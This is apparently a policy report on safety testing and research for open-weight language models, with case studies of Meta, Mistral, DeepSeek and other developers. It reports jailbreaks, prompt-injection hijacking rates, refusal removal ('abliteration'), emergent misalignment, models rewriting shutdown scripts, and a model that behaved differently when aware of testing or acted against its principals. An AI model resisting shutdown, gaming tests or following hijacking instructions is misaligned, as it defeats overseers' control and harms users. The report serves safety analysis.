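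An invented example shows how far a correction might reach. Suppose a model with a newly discovered flaw has 10,000 deployments, meaning separate installations or services that use it. The developer's own service supports 2,000 of them, and the developer fixes those at once. The other 8,000 run downloaded weights, and a quarter of them switch to the corrected version within six months. By then 4,000 deployments have the correction and 6,000 don't. If they switch at a steady rate, an average of only 3,000 have the correction during those six months.

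Large hosting companies could greatly increase the number of deployments a correction reaches. Suppose one host runs 3,000 of 8,000 deployments and updates them all, while a quarter of the remaining 5,000 switch on their own. The correction then reaches 4,250 of the 8,000, compared with 2,000 if the host did nothing and a quarter of all the deployments switched. An outsider who finds a flaw may therefore protect more people by persuading one host to act than by posting a general warning.

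How much the uncorrected deployments matter depends on the flaw. If it lets a malicious email take over an AI agent, each deployment that switches to the corrected version becomes safer. But a determined person seeking instructions for making a weapon needs only one uncorrected copy that will provide them. Correcting 9,000 deployments instead of 4,000 would stop few such people, though it would make casual misuse less convenient.

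### What testing can still achieve after release

A finding that comes too late to change the weights can still help people choose between models. A company building an agent that reads customers' emails would benefit from knowing that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open models CAISI tested. A business could learn from Cisco's figures not to judge a model by its responses to single questions.

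Testing can also show which defences to put around a model. Concordia's results suggest that external guardrails help a lot, since they cut the rate of rewritten shutdown scripts by 70%. FAR.AI's results show that a host can also block some attacks by limiting what users control. One of its three jailbreaks required the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer, and another required access to the system message, which contains background instructions that ordinary chatbot users don't normally see. A service that withholds both would block those two attacks as FAR.AI ran them, but it would still be vulnerable to the old V3.2 jailbreak, which needs only an ordinary prompt.

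Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, argued in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in isolation. This is good advice for a careful business, but it won't stop deliberate misuse.

A later version can benefit from earlier findings if the developer acts on them. The April version of V4 Pro was vulnerable to an attack that outsiders had already published, but the August version was much safer overall. If a contest turned each finding into a permanent test, the developer would run old attacks on every new model and be less likely to release one that was vulnerable to them.

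Outside testing also puts pressure on developers. By November 2026 DeepSeek had commissioned an outside test whose results it could not veto, and Tencent had worked with two safety companies to test its Hy4 model before release. If public criticism led them to pay for these tests, outside work increased their own spending. But they could also have paid because they feared new regulation or wanted to win foreign customers.

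### Which tests need to come before release

Tests of dangerous abilities lose the most value if they happen only after release. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon once someone had removed its safeguards, the best response might be to keep the weights private, which is impossible after the developer has published them. Later testing could still warn governments and help them prepare. Testing before release also has to cover a version without any safeguards, and DeepSeek's December 2026 promise to switch off its server filters doesn't guarantee that.

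Tests of how a model develops during training need to start even earlier. Højmark and Newman argued that researchers should look for the reasoning they found in GLM-5.3 throughout training, not only in the finished model. An outsider with the final weights can see that a model reasons in this way, but can't see when the behaviour began or whether it influenced what the model learned. An outside tester working inside a closed company might learn more about this than thousands of people with an open model.

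Tests of trained-in safeguards lose less value when they are done after release. Testing before release lets the developer correct the version that everyone will download, so every deployment in the example would start with the correction. After release, the same finding can still improve filters and the next version. The loss is greater for a popular model whose users rarely update.

Tests of hijacking and longer conversations keep much of their value after release, at least for businesses willing to act on the results. Those businesses can add a filter, restrict an agent's permissions or choose another model. Having many outside testers is also most useful for these tests, because they can try the model in languages and applications its developer never considered.

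Outsiders can sometimes prepare before a dangerous open model exists. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Defenders can therefore use tests of closed models to anticipate what open models may soon be able to do, although the warning time is getting shorter. They can't use those tests to predict how good a particular open model's safeguards will be.

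Moonshot and Z.ai both offered a hosted service before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders some time to test the models. For Kimi K3 the gap was 11 days, and the government institutes used seven of them to test the model and publish their results. With a gap of several months, a developer could receive reports, retrain the model and retest it while still able to correct every copy. The longer wait would also delay the businesses and researchers who need the weights, and give competitors time to release their own models first.

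## Safety research that outsiders do on open weights

Outside researchers also use open-weight models to study questions that matter for all language models, such as how a model comes to refuse a request, or how training on one task changes its behaviour on others. This research seldom settles whether a company should release a particular model. Based on the economic models, though, a developer may be more tempted to rely on outsiders for research than for testing.

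### How much research depends on open weights

No one seems to have published a count of how much safety research needs a model's weights. The closest count covers research of every kind. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed the most-cited papers whose title or abstract named one of eight selected families of open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Of the 516 papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. About two-thirds of those fine-tuned a model, and 27% examined its internal workings. The review also found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them relied on sending prompts.

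This doesn't mean that 47% of research needs weights, because many of the other papers mentioned a model without using it. The sample left out papers that named no model in the abstract, as well as companies' private research on open models. It included work with little bearing on safety, such as fine-tuning models to make them better at chemistry.

In a broader count, *Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) found that 6,198 papers on the preprint server arXiv had named a particular language model in the title or abstract by June 2024. About 52% named an open model and 63% a closed one, with some naming both. Researchers may name a model only to compare their own with it, so these figures overstate use.

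*Modelpedia* (2026) is a catalogue of 1,026 findings about existing models, which a language model extracted from papers at one large machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025. Many of the findings about open models came from changing something inside the model, but hardly any of those about closed models did. The catalogue excludes findings about models that the researchers had trained or fine-tuned themselves, so it would miss many of the experiments for which weights are most useful.

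Universities do much of this work, though often with companies. Among Miller and colleagues' papers, 87% had an author at a university and 50% had one at a company, including 35% with both. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and reliability papers from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced 795 papers and the companies 383, but other researchers cited the companies' work more. The count leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and all non-profit and government institutes. It probably understates Meta's output, because the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, and it doesn't record which models the papers used.

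Information about funding is even less specific. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that public and non-profit bodies are the main supporters of AI research, while large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at leading conferences. The study covers all AI research, not only safety. It counted only funding that authors acknowledged in their papers, so it misses most of what companies spend on their own researchers' salaries.

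### What researchers can do only with weights

Researchers can use a closed model to show that a behaviour is possible, since one case of a chatbot deceiving a user shows that it is capable of deception. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that most stronger conclusions are unreliable because the company can change the model without notice. In one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Hidden instructions and filters can also affect a hosted model's answers. Researchers who download a model's weights can keep one version and run it without those additions.

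Weights also let researchers record and alter a model's internal activity as it answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, depends on this access. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests may not catch a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. They consider it an open question whether current interpretability methods can do better.

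In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, comparing each model's average internal activity on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. In each model, the difference gave a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing that direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Makers of safety-stripped models soon adopted the technique, calling it "abliteration". The study explained how refusal works in several developers' models, but it also made refusal much easier to remove.

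Outsiders can use similar knowledge to strengthen a model. Miller and colleagues describe researchers in Singapore who identified and edited a few layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety. The edited models resisted jailbreaks and still answered ordinary prompts well. There is no public sign that Meta or Mistral put the edit into an official release, so it probably protected few of those models' users.

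Finally, researchers can retrain a model under controlled conditions, for example by training two copies in the same way on different data, so that any difference in behaviour must come from the data. Some closed developers sell a limited version of this. Miller and colleagues describe OpenAI's service as accepting up to 512 megabytes of data and not showing what changes inside the model. To study a model's original training, researchers also need its training data and copies saved during training, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its OLMo models and EleutherAI for its Pythia models.

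### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising dictators or recommending that AI enslave people. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, called emergent misalignment, surprised many safety researchers.

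Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect apparently came from the bad intent that the examples implied, not from the code alone. It also appeared in open models, most clearly in one of Alibaba's coding models.

The researchers discovered this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-4o's weights, but outsiders needed open models to investigate the cause. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, small enough for almost any university to study. In related work, they took a direction from the internal activity of one misaligned Qwen model and used it to suppress the misbehaviour in copies they had trained on different data.

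OpenAI responded with its own research. In June 2025, its staff reported that a pattern inside GPT-4o, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, largely controlled the effect. They could reverse the misalignment with a few hundred harmless training examples. The outsiders' discovery therefore complemented OpenAI's safety work by leading the company to do more. It is unclear whether the discovery also changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, which came out two months later.

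*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared how susceptible eight open-weight models were to developing bad behaviour after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, as a share of the largest increase possible. A score near 0 means the fine-tuning caused almost no increase.

| Model | Developer | Susceptibility |
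|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Mistral | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Google | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 0.001 |

The two newest models, from Google and Alibaba, did best, and both did much better than their companies' earlier models. Size doesn't easily explain Alibaba's improvement, because its new model is slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B. The companies may have trained their models to resist the effect, or the improvement may be a by-product of better training in general. The new models may also have seen published examples of emergent misalignment during training, in which case they might do worse on unfamiliar data.

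None of the four companies seems to have said publicly that it changed a model or added a test because of this research. The scores are consistent with outsiders' work having influenced Google's and Alibaba's models, but they don't prove that it did. The scores show no sign of this for Mistral, whose model was by far the most susceptible.

### Tools that Google released

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activity in one part of a model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of a city. Making Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, more than most universities could afford.

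Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used these tools to study why models make things up. They asked Gemma 2 about athletes, films, cities and songs, only some of which it could recall facts about. They found some features that were active when the model recognised a name and others that were active when it did not. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model decline questions it could have answered, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the base version of Gemma 2, which had not been trained to chat, but they also controlled the chat version's refusals, so chat training had apparently made use of an existing mechanism.

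Google could use this to help later models answer "I don't know" when they should, but there is no public sign that it did. The study was only partly outside work, because two of its four authors had helped build Gemma Scope.

Other researchers have used the tools with less help from Google. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined how safety behaviour is tied to the language of a prompt in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The researchers used Gemma Scope for all 42 layers of the Gemma model, but had to train 60 autoencoders themselves for the other two. Google's spending had made Gemma cheaper to study, which should attract more outside research to it than to its rivals.

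In December 2025, Google released a second set of tools, for its Gemma 3 models. It therefore kept funding this research while outsiders were doing more of it. Google might have continued even without outside interest, because it also uses such tools in its own research.

### Which research a developer could stop funding

Every developer can learn from emergent misalignment that narrow training may have broad effects, but someone has to test the next Mistral model to find out whether it is susceptible. The 2026 comparison makes this test easier to run, since a developer can fine-tune its new model on similar datasets before release and check how it behaves.

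A developer could therefore stop funding general research without immediately affecting its products. If Mistral had no interpretability researchers, it could still read about Gemma's features and Qwen's misalignment directions. It would be somewhat less able to judge which results apply to its own models, especially since outsiders often study small or old models, but nobody outside Mistral would notice this quickly. By contrast, if Mistral stopped testing its models before release, no outsider could take over without its cooperation, and the models' faults would soon become public.

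There is some evidence that developers borrow general methods in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that major developers are adopting researchers' techniques for making models harder to tamper with, and gives gpt-oss as an example. This borrowing is hard to trace to particular studies. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, appeared only days after gpt-oss, so OpenAI must have got the idea of filtering training data from elsewhere. OpenAI also still ran its own worst-case test of the finished model, whatever methods it borrowed.

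Bias research looks more like a case of outsiders replacing companies' own work. Strauss and colleagues found that companies had concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and concluded that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Companies may have left these subjects to academics because academics already covered them. Strauss and colleagues instead favor the explanation that companies study what helps them sell products. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't show whether companies cut back after academics took up the subjects. In addition, most of the companies they studied mainly sell closed models.

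A fall in published research is even weaker evidence. The companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. But Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have been keeping results from competitors, in which case it could have published less while spending more.

In the two cases above, OpenAI and Google responded to outside interest by doing more research or releasing more tools. Cases like these are the most likely to become public. If a developer quietly decides not to study emergent misalignment because universities already do, it has nothing to publish. The lack of visible cutbacks in general research is therefore only weak evidence that developers haven't made any.

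### Who should pay for outside research

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open-source AI can't rely on volunteers and corporate goodwill. They think safety work, including red-teaming, training models to behave well and watching for new harms, needs steady investment that volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably supply. Developers also make many decisions that affect safety when they choose the training data, long before outsiders receive the weights.

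Tan and colleagues also complain that outside contributors create tests, datasets and training techniques that they think of as shared, but much of the value goes to large companies, including those that keep their own models closed. They want governments to pay for more of the computing power, data and training that open models need. Under their proposal, universities, national laboratories and other publicly accountable institutions would run the models, and companies would make commitments on openness and safety. Four of the eight authors belong to the Public AI Network, which promotes this idea. The paper gives no figures for how much safety work volunteers do or how often it lapses.

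Some outside groups have done safety research on open weights for years. EleutherAI began as an online group of volunteers in 2020 and has since released training data, the Pythia models and a set of testing tools that Tan and colleagues call a de facto industry standard. In 2025 it helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* study. The Allen Institute has produced a guard model and fully open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project let researchers examine large open models on shared computers free of charge, so a small university group doesn't have to buy its own.

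These examples show that outsiders can sustain safety research, but they also support much of Tan and colleagues' argument. EleutherAI trained models on an American government supercomputer and relied on donated processors for its filtering work. Public money supports both the British institute and the Deep Inference Fabric. None of these projects depends on unpaid evening work, as Log4j did. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, whose participants favour openness, also concludes that open safety research needs to expand.

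The complaint that closed companies benefit is less convincing as a safety argument. If Anthropic learns something from a study of Llama, Claude's users may become safer and Llama's users lose nothing. Safety would suffer if companies contributed less because they could use what others publish, or if contributors gave up because they felt exploited. Tan and colleagues don't show that either has happened in safety research. Companies were also involved in half of the papers that Miller and colleagues examined, so they contribute research as well as use it.

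Public funding could lead developers to spend less on safety themselves. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and similar companies would gain if governments paid to run open models. Free government safety tests would also save these companies money. Tan and colleagues propose securing commitments from companies and making access for auditors a condition of public funding, but these measures would reduce the risk only if the commitments covered how much testing the companies do themselves.

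The risk is probably smaller for general research, since a company has less reason to fund work that benefits all its rivals too. Governments could therefore fund shared tools and studies like those on emergent misalignment without displacing much private spending. They could leave developers to pay for tests of their own releases, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI.

Training fully open models at public expense would help researchers most with questions about how training data affects behaviour, but the results might apply less well to the models most people use. In January 2026, according to Tan and colleagues, people downloaded one Llama 3.1 model about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for a recent OLMo model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers,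 but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

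## Case reports on developers' own safety staff and testing

Developers of open-weight models seldom disclose how many safety staff they employ or what they spend on safety. The public record is mostly news reports about reorganisations, documents companies publish with their models and, more recently, written safety policies. If a developer had let outsiders replace its own safety work, it would probably have cut staff or tests after pointing to outside scrutiny, and someone at the company might have given that scrutiny as a reason.

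### Meta's safety staff from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Meta reported that more than 350 people had helped red-team Llama 2, including employees, contract workers and outside suppliers. That same month, it asked the community to help find problems. Four months later, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure.

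Meta kept most of these people and said it wanted them closer to the development of its products, although the timing alone makes this look like a cut that followed an appeal. The team had already lost members in a restructuring earlier that year, when Meta was laying off about 10,000 people. The move may have changed the team's independence more than the amount of safety work. A specialist inside a product group can influence a model earlier, but may find it harder to object when the group wants to release it.

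Meta's testing did not obviously shrink afterwards. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 alongside Zuckerberg's essay on open-source AI. In its paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described two experiments on how much they could help an attacker. In one, 62 employees attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model. In the other, pairs of people planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta reported no significant benefit from the model in either. It gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the second experiment, but both were harder and more expensive tests than asking a model forbidden questions.

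The clearest cuts were at Meta in 2025. In May, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its internal risk assessments, in which staff had checked changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp for harm to users. According to documents NPR saw, Meta was also considering automating assessments in sensitive areas, including AI safety. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. In October, it told employees in its risk organisation that automated checks had reduced the need for some of their jobs.

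That same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, wrote to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Published accounts don't show how many of the 600 worked on safety.

By then Meta had become more cautious about openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The October cuts came after Meta had weakened its public appeal to outsiders' safety work, which is evidence against that appeal having caused them. Meta could still have been relying on outside work that it no longer talked about, but nothing in its published explanations suggests this.

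### The Muse Spark report

Meta's most extensive published safety testing was on a model that it kept closed. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is 158 pages long and lists two teams as authors, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and one for AI security. Meta therefore still had staff for this work six months after the October cuts, though the team names don't show how many people that was.

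After testing, Meta could not rule out that Spark, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk" in that area. In response, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who kept making them, and set up longer-term monitoring of possible attackers. With these safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released Spark inside its assistant, Meta AI.

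The detection and monitoring depend on Meta running the model and being able to see what people ask, so neither would come with downloaded weights. Wang's remark in May 2026 that Spark was unsuitable for open release is consistent with this.

Outsiders also tested Spark before launch. Apollo Research found that Spark showed awareness of being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then found that this awareness had affected Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or had influenced the decision to launch. An external team of human testers found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before the launch.

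In both cases the outside work gave Meta's staff more to do, so it complemented their own work. The outsiders also did it without published weights. A company that wants outsiders to find faults in time to correct them can give a few of them early access, although it then chooses who they are.

The report includes some unflattering results. An automated attacker that could adapt over several messages got Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Spark also complied with 26.0% of the harmful tasks in a test for AI agents, more than twice the rate of either rival. But attempts to misuse Spark for hacking succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with at least 31.7% for the others.

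### What Meta tested in Muse Glimmer

In August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta had distilled Glimmer from a larger model, Spark, by training it to imitate Spark. Anyone may use, modify and sell Glimmer, and it can run on a powerful home computer.

According to Meta's model card on Hugging Face, Glimmer falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Spark. Meta still assessed Glimmer, running chemical and biological tests but inferring the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control, which covers AI systems that escape effective human oversight. It based those ratings on Spark's "moderate or lower" rating in both areas and Glimmer's broadly weaker capabilities.

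Meta's published chemistry and biology scores support the claim that Glimmer is weaker. They also allow a comparison with Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published in July:

| Test | Muse Glimmer (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
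| General knowledge related to biological weapons | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| General knowledge related to chemical weapons | 75.2% | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored below Spark on every test, though only slightly on some. Inferring Glimmer's cyberattack ability from Spark's is reasonable. Spark had solved none of the ten scenarios in one demanding hacking test, and a weaker model is unlikely to do better. But Meta had also cited Spark's refusals and the company's monitoring for misuse when it explained the cyber rating. Someone running Glimmer at home can remove its refusals, and Meta can't monitor how they use it.

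The loss-of-control rating is harder to carry over, because a less capable model may be more inclined to misbehave. In one set of tests that gave models a motive to act against the people they worked for, Spark scored 47.7 for misbehaviour, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Glimmer learned from Spark, so it may have picked up some of this tendency, though further training could have reduced or increased it. The card gives no result for Glimmer on those tests.

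The two models also have different uses. Meta rated Spark for use inside Meta AI, and treated most of its agent tests as a future baseline because attackers could not yet exploit outside tools connected by users. Meta built Glimmer specifically to act as an agent, calling tools and carrying out long tasks on people's own computers. Meta did test whether hidden instructions could hijack Glimmer, and these attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a similar-sized Google model and 40.3% for one from Alibaba.

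The card nearly describes a division of safety work between Meta and outsiders. Meta wrote that "developers should perform their own safety testing", strongly recommended additional guardrails, and asked people to report bugs through its public Hugging Face page. One set of Glimmer files was downloaded about 137,000 times in a month, so many people could have found faults, and their testing would fill some of the gaps in Meta's. However, Meta had given similar advice with earlier Llama models, including ones it tested more heavily, and it did not cite outside testing as its reason for inferring the two ratings.

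Glimmer's size is a simpler explanation for the lighter testing, because a closed developer would probably also test a small model less than its flagship. Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta later promised to release, would be a better comparison because it is much closer to the model in the 158-page report. If Meta tested an open Spark 1.2 far less than the closed original, size could not explain the difference.

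Meta also justified the two releases differently. It held Spark to a fixed threshold, even though the report shows that one unnamed open model outscored Spark by 56.3 to 50.0 on a test of the main obstacles to a biological attack. For Glimmer, Meta argued that the model was unlikely to make new threats possible because larger open models were already more capable. Kimi K3 outscored Spark on three of the six tests in the table, so the same comparison might justify releasing a model similar to Spark. Spark's "high risk" rating was based on more than these tests, but they show how much the choice of standard can matter.

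Zuckerberg promised that independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. This could make Meta state which standard it is using. The directors would need to see test results as well as criteria, because a strict threshold achieves little if managers can infer that a model meets it.

### Mistral's gradual additions

Mistral released its first model without moderation in September 2023, when it had little public safety work to cut. It has since added safety tools and commitments, many of which fit Mensch's view that application makers should handle guardrails.

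In April 2024 Mistral joined other AI companies in adopting child-safety principles drawn up with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. The next month it signed the Seoul commitments, a voluntary international agreement. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the agreement encourages companies to identify unacceptable capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reaches them. In November 2024 it began offering customers a moderation service that sorts text into categories of harm, and it later released Shieldstral. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

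These steps show that Mistral now does more safety work than it did publicly in 2023, but not how thoroughly it tests its models before release. Large 2, from July 2024, still had no moderation mechanism. Mistral doesn't seem to have disclosed how many people work on safety, so outsiders couldn't easily tell if the number rose or fell.

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were about 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it benefits from alarming results. Mistral told the Financial Times that it had zero tolerance on child safety, was working with Thorn to red-team for this problem, and would examine the findings. Outside testers had again found a serious fault after release, and Mistral promised more work rather than leaving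 the problem to others.

Mistral's case shows why a search for job cuts could miss crowding out. A company that expects others to handle safety may never hire safety staff, which leaves no cuts for newspapers to report. Of these companies, Mistral has come closest to citing outside work as a reason for doing less, in Mensch's 2023 argument. But Mistral was then a few months old, with a small staff and a strong incentive to release something quickly, so it might have skipped moderation even if it hadn't expected anyone else to supply it.

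### DeepSeek's testing before its policy

DeepSeek published little about safety when its R1 model became famous in January 2025. That September, it reported safety tests it had run on R1 and the earlier V3 in the journal *Nature*. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek was the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. It used both standard tests and its own, and found that open models were particularly vulnerable to attacks.

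DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it published. DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly evaluated its models for the most serious risks. The scope and date of that evaluation remained unknown. Sarah Sun, who runs a non-profit in Singapore, said Chinese companies are more discreet about risk assessments than American companies, which publish them partly to help raise money. The length of a published safety report may therefore reflect a company's need for investors as well as how much testing it does.

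Private testing gives little reassurance to people deciding whether to use a model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this was no reason to skip safety testing, because a developer needs to know when its models become dangerous. DeepSeek's training data was also hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired the data, although DeepSeek had said in general terms that it collected and filtered public information.

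The evaluation that DeepSeek later commissioned from Concordia AI also covered dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks and biology. The August version of V4 Pro remained behind the best open and closed models in these areas. It could still help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

About a week after Concordia published its results, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, partly because they let outsiders inspect and verify how a model behaves. It also argued that customisable defences make society less dependent on any one closed system.

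The policy nevertheless gives DeepSeek more work to do before an open release than before a hosted one. The company must approve the two separately, so permission to offer a model on its website doesn't include permission to publish the weights. It will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards are enough. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open models and leading closed ones:

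| Tier | Model's level in a risk area | Requirements for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis of critical risks, mitigation, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

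赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that a model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier. Grading each area separately is sensible because a model that is mediocre at mathematics could still be unusually good at persuading people, and an average would hide this.

However, the tiers depend on what others have released. If a rival publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek could move its own from L2 to L1 without making it any safer. The policy partly addresses this by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. A series of small additions should then be visible, though the record helps only if somebody acts on it.

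A model with weak safeguards can also be placed in a low tier. Concordia's comparison suggests that the August version of V4 Pro would have qualified as L1, yet it did poorly in Concordia's shutdown and jailbreak tests when it had no external guardrails. DeepSeek's standard assessment could still stop such a model, but it would not need special committee approval.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two deputies. According to Liu, they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a release manager to overrule an unfavorable safety result, although both groups still work for DeepSeek.

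For L3 models, DeepSeek promises to document its safety margin internally but not to publish the full analysis. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Outsiders will be able to inspect the released model but not the main argument for releasing it. Each model card must at least confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain its decision.

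The policy does assign some safety work to outsiders. As 程 explains, to reduce the risks of open releases, DeepSeek publishes model cards, and sometimes technical reports, so that others can examine the model and businesses can use it safely. DeepSeek will also follow public research on released models and accept problem reports. It carries out the other measures itself, such as filtering training data and training the model to behave safely. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will favour measures that remain effective after release.

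Developers can also restrict how people use their models through licences and acceptable-use terms, but DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which imposes almost no restrictions. Separate terms might deter a business with a legal department but would do little against an anonymous attacker.

DeepSeek also borrowed from outside research for its critical risk categories, which refer to a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to invent all of its own categories, but it still has to apply them to each model.

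On paper, DeepSeek has combined an appeal to outside inspection with more internal checks. The policy was two days old on 5 December 2026, so nobody could yet see how it affected a release. Liu cautions that companies may not keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The first useful test would be a model that DeepSeek offers through its website but declines to publish, or publishes after a delay.

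### Other Chinese developers

Most Chinese models come with no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

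These figures probably overstate the lack of testing. Companies may test privately, and a list of releases can include several sizes of one model or minor updates that share the same tests. The list also covers companies that keep some of their best models closed. Even so, users had almost no published results when they first chose a model. If developers were counting on outsiders to fill this gap, they gave those outsiders few published results to build on.

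Z.ai shows signs of change. It began publishing cyber scores with GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework that calls for worst-case testing. Alibaba discloses few test results but still spends money on safety, as its guard models show.

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data and exercises from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But it also argued that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

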